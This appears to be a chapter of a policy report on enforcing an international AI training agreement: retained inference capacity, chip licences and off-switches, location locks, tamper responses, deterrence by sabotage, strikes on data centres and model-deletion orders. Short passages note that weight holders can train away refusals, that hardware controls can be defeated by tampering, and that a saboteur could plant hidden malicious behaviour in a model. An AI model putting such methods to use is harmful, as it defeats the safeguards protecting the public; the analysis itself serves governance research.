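A copy can work on more than one task at a time. One of vLLM's suggested set-ups accepts hundreds of requests at once, though fewer fit when the tasks are long. If each copy handled 100 tasks, 1,000 chips could work on about 12,500 tasks at once, and 100,000 chips on about 1.25 million. Nvidia's set-ups for Kimi K2.6 produce about 50 tokens per second for each user, several times faster than most people read.

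Larger installations also process more tokens per chip. Models like Kimi K2 use only a small part of their weights for each token, so chips run them efficiently only when processing many requests together. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes spreading the model over 128 H200s for this reason, which lowers the cost per token. A violator left with a few small clusters would lose this efficiency as well as most of its running copies of the model.

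### Harm from one copy and advantage from many

Some harms need only one copy of the model. The clearest case is publication, which needs no AI chips. If the violator or a thief posts the weights online, any government or criminal group can get the model, and no later agreement with the violator will reverse that. A single running copy could also help someone plan a biological attack, although that person would still have to do the laboratory work.

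Cyberattacks are another example. Mistral Large 4 scores 51% on a test of whether a model can find, confirm and repair software flaws. Finding and confirming flaws is as useful to an attacker as to a defender. Mistral trained the model to refuse malicious requests, and in Mistral's own tests it refused 96.6% of them. But someone who holds the weights can usually remove these refusals with further training, and a violator building its own model needn't add them.

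Running one copy of Kimi K3 isn't expensive. Hyperstack ran it on 32 rented H100s for $64 an hour, or about $1,500 a day, even though the H100 isn't on the model's official chip list. The system was answering requests 11 minutes after the software started.

Chip limits designed to prevent training don't stop a violator from running a model it already has. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Together they have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, just enough for an 8-bit copy of Mistral Large 4. The smallest version would run on a desktop computer that isn't on any register of AI chips.

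Scher and colleagues argue that a halt must come before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would require more invasive measures than their draft contains.

Advantages that depend on large amounts of work need many copies of a model. A government might want a model to write most of its software, analyse its intelligence reports or carry out research in thousands of laboratories. If it went from 12,500 copies to 125, it could still do some of this, but with a hundredth of the capacity. Taking away chips is therefore worthwhile even when the violator keeps every file.

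AI research may not slow in proportion to the chips a violator loses. Gan assumes that the pace of progress rises with the square root of the computing devoted to research, because additional experiments bring diminishing returns. A violator that lost 99% of its chips would then keep 10% of its pace at a given level of capability. The assumption may not hold over such a large range, but if it is even roughly right, a violator with a strong model and a small cluster could keep making slow progress.

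These cases differ in the *retained share*, the fraction of the gain from cheating that a violator keeps after governments catch it and respond. If a response cuts the violator's chips from 100,000 to 1,000, the retained share is about 1% for work that depends on the number of copies and perhaps 10% for AI research. For a harm that needs only one copy, it remains 100%.

The violator may also have chips that the response doesn't reach. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100s) but may miss smaller ones. At 16 H100s per copy, a facility just below that size could run about 600 copies. Epoch AI also could not trace some AI chips to an owner, and some of those could be in hidden clusters.

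Inference is easier to hide than training. Chips training a model must exchange large amounts of data to keep a single set of weights up to date. Separate copies of a finished model don't need to communicate, so a violator could spread 1,000 chips across dozens of buildings with no fast link between them. Limits on the connections between chips would slow further training. But if the limits applied between groups of 128 chips, an example from Scher and Thiergart, each group of B200s could still run up to 16 copies of the model.

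### How long a retained model stays ahead

A violator that has the world's best model when it is caught may not keep that lead for long. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in late July 2026, when the model was close to the best closed models on several tests. By the end of October, three other open-weight models had passed it on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Kimi K3 scored 21%, while Mistral Large 4 scored 41%, GLM-5.3 scored 40% and a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 31%.

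The size of the change depends on the test. On FrontierCode 2.0, which measures whether the people in charge of a software project would accept a model's code, Kimi K3 scored 17.3% and the new leader, Mistral Large 4, scored 19.7%. Kimi K3 lost the lead on both tests within three months, but on this one it was still nearly as useful as Mistral Large 4.

Other estimates of how long a lead would last are also in months. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. In Gan's model, a follower that starts six months behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because the follower learns partly from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months.

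A secret model might keep its lead longer than Gan's figures suggest. In the 12-month case, the follower gets about 81% of its initial progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. If a violator had hidden its work, competitors would have no papers to learn from and couldn't distil the model without access to it. They would have to repeat more of the research themselves, although learning that a method works can be a useful hint.

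All these estimates assume that somebody else is advancing. Under an agreement that limits everyone, the honest parties don't advance, so the violator keeps its lead for as long as they comply. To overtake the violator, they would have to exceed the limits themselves, which would restart the race the agreement was meant to stop. Otherwise, they have to limit what the violator can do with its model.

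If a harm needs only one copy of a model, the model's absolute ability matters more than the lead, and that ability doesn't decline with age. A model that can find serious flaws in today's software will still be able to find them in five years. It will become less dangerous only as people repair those flaws and improve their defences. Better models may help with that work, but an agreement that forbids them would also slow it.

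## Can the chips be disabled remotely?

A violator that has kept its model's weights still needs chips to run many copies of the model. Engineers have designed AI chips that an authority could switch off remotely. But these designs work best on chips that nobody has tampered with, so they would work less well when an authority wants to switch off chips because of tampering.

### How an operating licence works

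Petrie and colleagues consider an expiring licence the only reliable way to disable a chip remotely, because an uncooperative owner controls every cable into the building and could block a shutdown command. A chip with an expiring licence needs regular permission to keep working, so the authority can disable it by not renewing the licence.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version for existing chips. It would be installed as an update to the chip's *firmware*, the low-level software that runs on the chip itself. Each licence is a small file that identifies one chip, has its own number and permits a set amount of work, measured in clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's operations). The regulator signs the file with a secret key. When the chip starts, it checks that the signature is genuine and that the licence is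 meant for that chip and hasn't been used before. It then records the licence as used and counts down the cycles as it works. When the count reaches zero, the chip halts until it gets another licence.

Petrie's sample licence grants 10¹⁵ cycles, enough for just under a week of continuous work on an H100 at a typical speed of roughly 1.7 billion cycles per second.

Petrie roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version would take six months. In the best case, regulators could have the system running within a year, even on chips already sold. Based on Nvidia's documentation, the H100 appeared to have the necessary security features. Petrie acknowledged that the details of the chips weren't public and that the design was vulnerable to physical attack.

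Two years later, Ansari still listed hardware off-switches and remote disabling among the mechanisms that lack working prototypes. Related products exist. Intel sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its processors, and in 2021 Nvidia limited how fast some of its graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency. Within a month of launching the first of these cards, Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit. Petrie warns that licences carry a similar risk, because an owner could keep exploiting a flawed firmware version on any chip that hadn't been updated past it.

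*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a later, more secure design. It would scatter thousands of small licence-checking circuits across each chip, each controlling an essential operation. An attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip. Ten thousand such circuits would use only about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. The design exists only on paper, and new hardware takes years to reach data centres. It is mainly intended to stop a secret private project with a budget of about $1 billion, and stopping a state that openly tries to unlock its chips is a more ambitious goal.

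### How licence length limits the delay

Suppose each licence lasts 14 days and the authority decides at a random moment to stop renewing. The chip then runs for another seven days on average and 14 at most. The same calculation for other licence lengths, with the 100,000 chips of the worked example, gives:

| Licence length | Average wait | Longest wait | Computing during the longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
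| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 14 days | 7 days | 14 days | 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 90 days | 45 days | 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The worked example allowed seven days for action, which 14-day licences would match on average. Petrie and colleagues suggest an interval close to the 90-day row, with chips that stop working unless their owner installs a firmware update about every three months. They would let the parties shorten that interval, and it would have to be much shorter to work as an off-switch.

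How much computing the violator keeps also depends on when the licences expire. If all 100,000 expire on the same day, the violator could keep the full cluster for anywhere from almost no time to two weeks after a decision to stop renewing them. If about 7,000 expire each day, the cluster shrinks steadily, and the violator always gets about seven days' worth of the full cluster's work. It therefore can't gain extra computing by timing its violation around a renewal date.

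If licences were very short, honest owners' chips would stop soon after losing their connection to the authority. Petrie therefore suggests licences that last for days, which would leave time to restore contact by satellite or bring new licences on a storage device. Memory may also limit how short licences can be on existing chips, because the firmware version has to record each used licence permanently and may have only tens or hundreds of bits of suitable memory to spare. With 100 spare bits and one used per licence, a chip in service for five years would need licences lasting about 18 days each. The chip could instead request fresh authorisation each time it starts, but this makes the system more complicated.

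Owners could also save up licences. Petrie's firmware design would ideally store several on the chip so that a late renewal doesn't interrupt honest users' work. A single spare 14-day licence would double the longest wait before the chip stops working to 28 days. To prevent hoarding, the regulator could issue more licences only after receiving signed proof that the chip had used its old ones.

### Chips that ignore a refusal

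Refusing to license a chip disables it only if the chip's licence check still works. If inspectors find opened enclosures, the owner most likely wanted to defeat the controls inside, including the licence check. The authority would then mainly disable chips that the owner had not tampered with.

Suppose the violator has opened 20,000 of its 100,000 chips. Refusing licences stops the other 80,000. If the violator was training on the opened chips alone, the refusal doesn't slow the run. If it was using every chip, it can continue at a fifth of the speed, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about five months instead of 29 days.

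The refusal has more effect after training, when the violator wants chips for inference. At eight chips per copy, the violator could run 2,500 copies of its model instead of 12,500. It would keep 20% of its capacity for work that depends on the number of copies, and about 45% for AI research if progress rises with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes. It would still keep 100% of its capacity for a harm that needs only one copy.

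A refusal also makes it harder for the violator to expand. Once caught, the violator has little reason not to open the remaining chips. If its technicians could open 500 a day, the other 80,000 would take 160 days, and most of those chips would sit idle until then. This benefit disappears if the violator finds a flaw that defeats the controls on every chip at once. Aarne and Petrie worry about such a flaw because the state that found it might also be able to block any change to the rules.

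Licences are more useful against thieves and smugglers, who may have no way to defeat the controls. Aarne and Petrie suggest refusing licences to chips that aren't at their registered locations. This would also help a government that had honestly lost some chips, because it could show other governments that nobody was licensing them.

One proposed safeguard against abuse of remote disabling would make it less effective. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip without a licence could fall back on a *baseline ruleset*, a short list of uses that no authority can forbid. One version would allow any work on a cluster small enough to seem harmless. But eight or 16 chips can run a trillion-parameter model, so a violator might divide its 80,000 unlicensed chips into small clusters and run a copy of the forbidden model on each. Another version would allow only models that the authorities had approved.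 This would block the forbidden model, but Petrie and colleagues point out that irrevocable approval is risky because a model's dangers may be discovered only later.

### Location locks

A *location lock* stops or restricts a chip that can't show it is in a permitted place. The chip exchanges signed messages with a *landmark*, a server whose position is known. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond proves that the chip is within 150 kilometres of the landmark. A slow reply is inconclusive because the network may have caused the delay, so O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume the chip is somewhere it isn't permitted. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, recommends that states consider requiring new chips to prove their location in order to function.

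A chip that checks its location every hour will stop within about an hour of starting up in a forbidden country, without anyone having to decide to disable it. But this location lock won't disable chips that an owner tampers with inside a registered data centre, because they are still where they should be.

Landmarks could still be used to disable chips remotely. If a landmark's operator refused to answer a particular chip, that chip would stop as though its licence had expired. Petrie and colleagues see this as open to abuse and suggest making the chips' messages anonymous, so that the operator can't single out one owner. That would protect honest owners, but it would also prevent anyone from using the landmarks to disable a known violator's chips.

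A lock can also stop an honest owner's chips by mistake if the network is slow. Data centres that stay off the internet for security would need some other arrangement.

### Deleting the key automatically

A tamper response needs no decision from any authority. Petrie and Aarne describe enclosures with a fine conductive mesh in their walls. If someone cuts the mesh, its electrical properties change, and the device erases its secret keys within milliseconds. A battery can keep the sensors working while the chip is unplugged.

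Without its signing key, the device can't produce reports that others will believe, but it may still compute. To prevent it from computing, the designers have to make a key necessary for starting the chip, for instance by encrypting firmware that the chip needs to run. Petrie and Aarne doubt that this would stop a sophisticated opponent, because one leaked copy of the firmware might unlock every chip. So they also describe ways to destroy the chip permanently, such as applying excessive voltage.

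If the reaction works, the chip stops without waiting for a human to act. The owner has no chance to misuse it, so it never contributes to a breakout window. No other mechanism here could respond in time to a violator with 100,000 chips, who needs only seven hours.

The drawback is that the device can't distinguish an attack from an accident. If one device in 1,000 reacted by mistake each year, an owner of 100,000 chips would lose 100. At $40,000 each, that would be $4 million a year from a fleet worth $4 billion, a loss most owners could insure against. A fault that affects many devices together is a greater danger. Some designs also monitor temperature, so a cooling failure might trigger every device in a hall. Losing 10,000 chips at once would cost $400 million.

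Deleting a chip's key is milder than destroying the chip, since a trusted facility could in principle examine the device and load a new key. The chip would still be out of service for days or weeks.

Petrie and colleagues would keep the sensors separate from the rest of the device, so that no one could trigger the deletion remotely. This would protect honest owners from foreign sabotage. But if a violator got past the sensors without setting them off, other governments couldn't trigger the deletion later.

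### Suspending chips before the facts are clear

In the worked example, confirming the tampering and deciding on a response take 44 days, during which the violator performs about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Suspending the chips briefly at the first serious alarm, instead of waiting for certainty, would prevent much of this computation, and the authority could lift the suspension if the alarm turned out to be false.

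An agreement could require the owner to switch off the suspect chips for a week while inspectors watched the power supply. Tampered chips may keep running even when they are refused a licence, so the order would also have to cover their electricity. The suspension would end after a week unless a second test also found tampering, and an innocent owner would receive compensation.

Suspending 100,000 chips for a week would cost about $34 million at $2 an hour for each chip, a recent rental price for an H100. The yearly cost depends on how often honest owners set off the alarm. If one broken seal were enough to trigger a suspension, the false alarm rate in the earlier illustration would mean nearly five suspensions a year. Compensation would come to about $160 million, or 9% of what the chips could earn in rent. If it took three broken seals, an honest owner would face a suspension about once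 every six years. The average cost would then be less than $6 million a year, or 0.3% of the rent, which looks affordable.

Rent understates the loss for some owners. An honest developer can resume training from a checkpoint and loses only time, but a company that answers customers' requests may lose those customers. The agreement could let such companies keep part of the site running under observation.

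Whether the owner obeys the order is also evidence, because a violator near the end of a run has a strong reason to refuse and an innocent owner who expects compensation has little. Suppose 5% of innocent owners and 70% of violators would refuse. A refusal would then raise the probability of a violation after a first alarm from about 2% to more than 20%. If a violator obeys, the run stops for a week.

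Making the accuser pay would discourage frivolous alarms, but it could make a poorer state hesitate to report a real one. A common fund would avoid that hesitation, and a limit on the number of suspensions per site could prevent harassment.

Slowing chips down is a milder option. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated a chip that can restrict access to parts of its memory system. Cutting some of these resources to an eighth of their normal level reduced performance by up to 80%, and the chip settled at its new speed in well under a thousandth of a second. They suggest that slowing a system could allow time for an investigation. If an 80% cut applied throughout the 14-day confirmation period, the violator would get less than three days' worth of full-speed computing.

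That figure is optimistic for this purpose. Ma and Forzani simulated inference but not training, and restrictions that slowed reading a prompt often had little effect on writing an answer, or vice versa. They also assume that nobody can alter the chip's hardware, which a broken seal gives inspectors reason to doubt. Throttling is therefore better suited to the unopened chips at a suspect site.

### Fear of the off-switch

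Ansari considers the main objection to remote disabling political rather than technical. Whoever controls the licences could stop a violator's chips, but also a rival's during a trade dispute. Many states would refuse to depend on such an authority.

The signing keys would also attract attackers. A thief could issue unlimited licences, and a saboteur who destroyed every copy of the keys could permanently disable the chips. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips.

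Nvidia has publicly opposed kill switches. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in way to disable chips would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments. Days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company over suspected "backdoors" in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. The company also has a commercial reason to oppose kill switches, because foreign customers may avoid chips that Washington can switch off. But Petrie argues in the firmware paper that licensing might let manufacturers sell to customers whom export controls now exclude.

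The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, has a clause that rules out requiring kill switches. The bill would require some way to show whether advanced chips sold abroad have been diverted, such as inspections, company declarations or location signals. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The bill could shorten the delay in detecting smuggled chips, but it wouldn't stop them from working.

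The Semiconductor Industry Association called even the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, that the company could do the tracking, according to Foster. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

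Supporters want to pass the bill as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Lawmakers were still negotiating the Act's final text in late November 2026, and Rehman expected it in December. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills that committee members want in the Act, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

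The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House introduced in July 2026, applies to AI models rather than chips. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown if a model took a risky action that its developer had not intended (Rozen, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, 2026). In late November Lieu was still trying to get these powers passed before the new Congress took office (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House*, 2026). A shutdown order only works if the developer obeys American law, so it would be no use against a foreign government that had trained a forbidden model in secret.

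### Requiring several states to agree

Sharing control among states is the usual answer to fears of abuse. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes licences as a "pause button" that governments or an international body could operate. Ansari finds that researchers have outlined shared control but not designed it in detail. One unsolved problem is what the chips should do if a state fails to respond.

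If *n* states can sign a chip's licence and the licence needs *k* signatures, disabling the chip requires *n* − *k* + 1 states to refuse to sign. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring only one signature, so that a chip stops only if every state refuses. This gives the strongest protection against abuse, but a violator that can sign could keep licensing its own chips, and the United States and China would almost certainly both be able to sign.

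If every state must sign, any one state can disable anyone's chips by withholding its signature. No state can then protect a violator with a veto, as can happen in the UN Security Council, but sabotage also becomes easy.

To illustrate the delay, suppose that each of five states takes between 0 and 60 days to decide, with every length equally likely, and that they decide independently. The average time until enough of them have refused would be:

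| Signatures a licence needs | Refusals needed to disable | If the violator isn't one of the five | If the violator is one of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 50 days | Never |
| 3 | 3 | 30 days | 36 days |
| 5 | 1 | 10 days | 12 days |

With 14-day licences, the chips would run for another seven days on average after that. Requiring three refusals instead of one therefore adds 20 to 24 days, in which 100,000 chips could perform 7 to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Real governments wouldn't decide independently. They might copy one another, which would speed up the refusals, or wait for one another, as the European governments and the United States sometimes did over Iran.

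An agreement could require more refusals for a longer shutdown. One state's refusal might suspend a site for a week, while anything longer would need three refusals, not counting the accused state's vote. This would limit the harm a single government could do by abusing its power, and give the others a week to examine the evidence while the chips that still obeyed their licences were idle.

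## Can the weights be seized, destroyed or made unusable?

If tampered chips ignore a remote shutdown, governments can still seize, sabotage or bomb the hardware, or order its owner to delete the model. They could also arrange beforehand for weights to work only on approved chips. Most of these measures can put a data centre out of use, but very few affect a copy of the weights that nobody can find.

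### Seizing the hardware

Seizure works best against a company on the government's own territory. With a warrant, police could be inside a data centre the same day. They would want to cut its network connections first, so that nobody could send the weights out during the raid. Switching off the power would stop the computing at once, but it would also soon erase the chips' working memory, which holds some of the best evidence of what they were doing. Investigators might prefer to pause the run and copy the memory before switching off the power.

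Removing the chips takes much longer than stopping them. The violator in the worked example has 12,500 servers, with eight chips in each. Each server weighs about 130 kilograms, so together they weigh more than 1,600 tonnes. The authorities would probably lock and guard the building rather than remove the servers.

Actual seizures have been far smaller. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash while investigating a smuggling network. At $40,000 a chip, $50 million would buy 1,250 chips, just over 1% of the violator's chips in the example.

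Governments can also reach a foreign violator's chips if the chips are in a country that is willing to help. That country can close a data centre on its own soil without attacking anyone. But a developer that rents chips abroad works over a network and can save checkpoints at home throughout the run, so the host country would get only the chips and any copies still on the site's drives.

Seizing chips from a major power on its own territory would mean invading it. Rivals could intercept shipments of new chips, which would limit the cluster's growth but wouldn't affect the chips already installed. A major power might surrender its chips in a settlement, but something else would first have to get it to negotiate.

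### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states threaten sabotage to stop one another from racing to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities in almost every field. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy.

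*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the premise that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. Each side would watch the other's projects and disrupt any that seemed to threaten its survival. Knowing this, both would avoid such projects. The main example of a project worth disrupting is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AIs develops the next generation without human help.

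The attacks would escalate in steps. A state might begin by secretly interfering with a training run, then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. The proposal includes measures to reduce the danger, such as explaining the steps in advance, building data centres away from cities and letting rivals verify what happens inside them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that mutual threats of sabotage may be the default outcome, and that they could lead countries to police themselves without any attack.

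Such a threat has to work before the violator finishes its model. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why by comparing the AI race with a nuclear standoff. Suppose a nuclear first strike costs *I* to carry out and disarms the enemy with probability *π*. If it fails, retaliation costs the attacker *D*. Striking is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

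If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, the prize must exceed 102 when the strike has a 50% chance of success, and 910 when the chance is 10%. Weapons that can survive a first strike therefore make attacking unattractive. AI has no equivalent under the analysis's assumption that the first state to build human-level AI it can control would dominate its rivals completely, leaving them no means of retaliating.

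Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM was never meant to depend on retaliation. They compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which aimed to prevent Iran from building a bomb. This answers the objection, but it also means that a late attack achieves little of what MAIM is meant to do.

### Objections about timing and detection

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that automated AI research is a very late point to intervene. A fleet of AIs writing ordinary software could switch to designing better AIs, and other states might not recognise the change in time. David Abecassis, a co-author of MIRI's draft treaty, has argued that the whole process could take days or weeks.

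Hendrycks and Khoja answer that by most projections it would take months or years. If it proved faster, states could set earlier limits and use inspections to enforce them. But even a few months is short compared with the nuclear cases, in which governments often took years to respond. In the worked example, 51 days already pass between the first sign and the effect, so the reply is convincing only if governments have decided beforehand what they will do.

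A violator might also advance in steps so small that none seems to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja don't think exact limits are necessary. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested that threat. Such ambiguity may well restrain a cautious state, but it is less useful to officials who have a report of broken seals and must decide whether to order an attack.

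*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) focuses on detection. A state could mistake a rival's stockpile of chips for a race to superintelligence when the rival was only building a national cloud service. It could also count chips carefully but miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, even though American intelligence was watching Chinese AI. Closer spying could make matters worse, because a spy who can measure a rival's progress can probably also steal the results.

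Hendrycks and Khoja regard these as dangers of any AI race and say their proposal would reduce them through transparency. MIRI considers this reasoning circular, because a state is supposed to gain access to its rival's data centres by threatening sabotage but can't make a precise threat until it has access.

Under an agreement on governed chips, the parties would grant access before anyone needed to threaten anything. But the register of chips and locations that inspectors rely on would also give an attacker a list of targets, so states that expect an attack may be reluctant to fill it in honestly.

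### What sabotage can destroy

Interfering with a training run does limited damage. MIRI points out that developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to the last good checkpoint, so interference that goes unnoticed for ten days would set the violator back by ten days.

Damaging the chips has a more lasting effect but is hard to do on a large scale through software. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that made Iranian centrifuges destroy themselves. MIRI estimates that it hit about 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. If an attack destroyed 11% of the violator's 100,000 chips, a 29-day run would take about 33 days. In two series of war games that the essay mentions, the American and Chinese teams often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but did not stop them.

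Sabotage could also spoil the weights themselves. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that an attacker might plant hidden malicious behaviour in a rival's model during training, or merely claim to have done so. Every later copy would carry the planted behaviour, including copies in secret locations. Even a false claim might make a government afraid to use the model for military work.

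Sabotaging a model during training is one of the few ways to reduce the value of a copy that nobody can find, but the saboteur must gain access before training ends. The violator can also go back to an earlier checkpoint if it works out when the interference began. And a model with hidden malicious behaviour is still capable, and may be more dangerous to everyone than it was before.

### The risk of war

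An attack on another country's data centres could start a war. Delaney considers a case in which the United States leads in AI and China is deciding whether to stop it. Delaney estimates a chance of about 70% that China would expect to lose nearly all its power. If China did expect this, Delaney estimates a 60% chance of attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months. If those attacks happened, there would be a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%.

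These are one researcher's judgements about a race without a treaty. Under a treaty, an attacker could cite the violation, which might win it more support. But the violator would have known about the threat of attack when it decided to cheat, and could have prepared by spreading out its chips or moving them underground.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND raised a different objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or rivals sabotage it. If the loss is the same either way, the state may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is still useful, since a determined state would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose less risky methods. If it continued despite several milder attacks, others would know its intentions and could justify stronger action. Their reply gives reasons to think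 the threat would slow a violator down, but most of the objection remains unanswered.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), proposes deterring conflict over AI by making the American AI industry more resilient. Resilience would make a surprise attack less tempting, but a violator with the same protection would be harder to stop. Delaney observes that this strategy and deterrence by sabotage call for opposite policies. Supporters of deterrence by sabotage might leave data centres somewhat exposed on purpose, while its opponents would harden them.

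### Physical attacks on data centres

In early March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged its infrastructure, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Strikes continued until early April. Tom's Hardware reports that Amazon expected repairs to take several months, though both regions were still partly working.

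Cloud companies group data centres into zones so that one zone can take over if another fails. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this precaution failed because the attack disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at once. The buildings suffered structural, fire and water damage. Customers with backups in another region could carry on from there, and Amazon urged customers to move.

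A violator would be in the same position as those customers. An attack can destroy or disable most of its computing in minutes and keep it out of use for months, but a backup in another city preserves the model. The facilities those customers used were also ordinary cloud facilities, which their owner had no reason to hide.

Spreading the chips out protects them too. Suppose the violator has twenty clusters of 5,000 chips, and a single strike on each has an independent 90% chance of destroying it. The chance of destroying all twenty is about 12%. On average two clusters survive, and their 10,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about nine and a half months. To prevent that, the attacker would have to find those clusters and strike again.

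### Protective actions in the draft treaty

The 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues would make such attacks lawful among its members under certain conditions. Its measures against secret violations can't stop a state that openly breaks the rules, so the draft also needs enforcement. The last resort is *Article XII* of If Anyone Builds It, which authorises "Protective Actions" against any state or group, inside or outside the treaty. These include cyberattacks, seizure of chip clusters and military strikes on AI hardware.

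A member may act if it has credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or is about to start. The action must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, it must first try other approaches, such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker must limit harm to civilians and may not use the operation to seize territory or change a government.

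The attacker must also publish a statement as soon as security permits, giving the action's purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping. In it, the attacker must promise to stop once the violator meets those conditions. The coalition's Executive Council reviews each action afterwards. Other members agree not to retaliate against a measured action or treat it as aggression.

These rules allow a fast response because one government can act without a vote, and the exception for emergencies lets it skip the Security Council. However, a government acting on poor evidence would face review only after the bombing.

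The promise not to retaliate is probably the weakest part. It doesn't bind states outside the treaty, and a state that has already broken the ban on training may not respect the ban on reprisals. The draft also bases the right to act on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Many governments would deny that training a model is an armed attack.

An action must end when the coalition's technical body certifies that the forbidden activity has stopped, when the violator verifiably surrenders or destroys its chips or other "ASI-enabling assets" (ASI is artificial superintelligence), or when the attacker decides that the threat has passed. Inspectors could certify that a cluster has been destroyed but not that the weights are gone, so an attacker that insisted on proof that the weights were gone would never have to stop.

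### Orders to delete a model

American regulators have been ordering companies to delete models since 2019, which lawyers call *algorithmic disgorgement*. The violations concerned personal data, not excessive training, but the remedy is the same. According to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, the rationale is that companies shouldn't profit from models trained on wrongfully obtained personal data.

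The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, first used the remedy against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users. The order covered the data and any "algorithms or equations" that came even partly from it. Wording this broad would be useful in an AI agreement because it would also cover a smaller model that a violator had trained on a forbidden model's answers. But the case offers little evidence about compliance, since Cambridge Analytica had already filed for bankruptcy.

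The next case, Everalbum, was a working business that ran a photo-storage app and used its customers' pictures to develop face recognition. According to the FTC, a January 2021 settlement required the company to delete the models and algorithms it had built with those pictures. The law firm Mintz (2024) reports that it had 90 days to do so. A year after the settlement, the company, renamed Paravision, sent the FTC a report saying it had deleted them. The report is the company's own statement, though Mintz takes it as proof that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms.

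A recent deletion also relied on the company's word. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave 3 million user photos to Clarifai, an AI company, which trained face-recognition models on them. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that the FTC began investigating after a newspaper article in 2019 and settled with OkCupid in March 2026. On 7 April Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photos, and nine days later it told a member of Congress that it had deleted the models. Reuters mentions no independent check. Clarifai didn't respond when asked how many models there were or how long they had been used.

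Companies probably obey most such orders. A false report to a regulator can bring heavy penalties, and any employee who knows about a hidden copy can reveal it. The copy would also be worth little to a company that could never openly sell it. A government that trained a forbidden model for its own secret use would have none of these reasons to comply.

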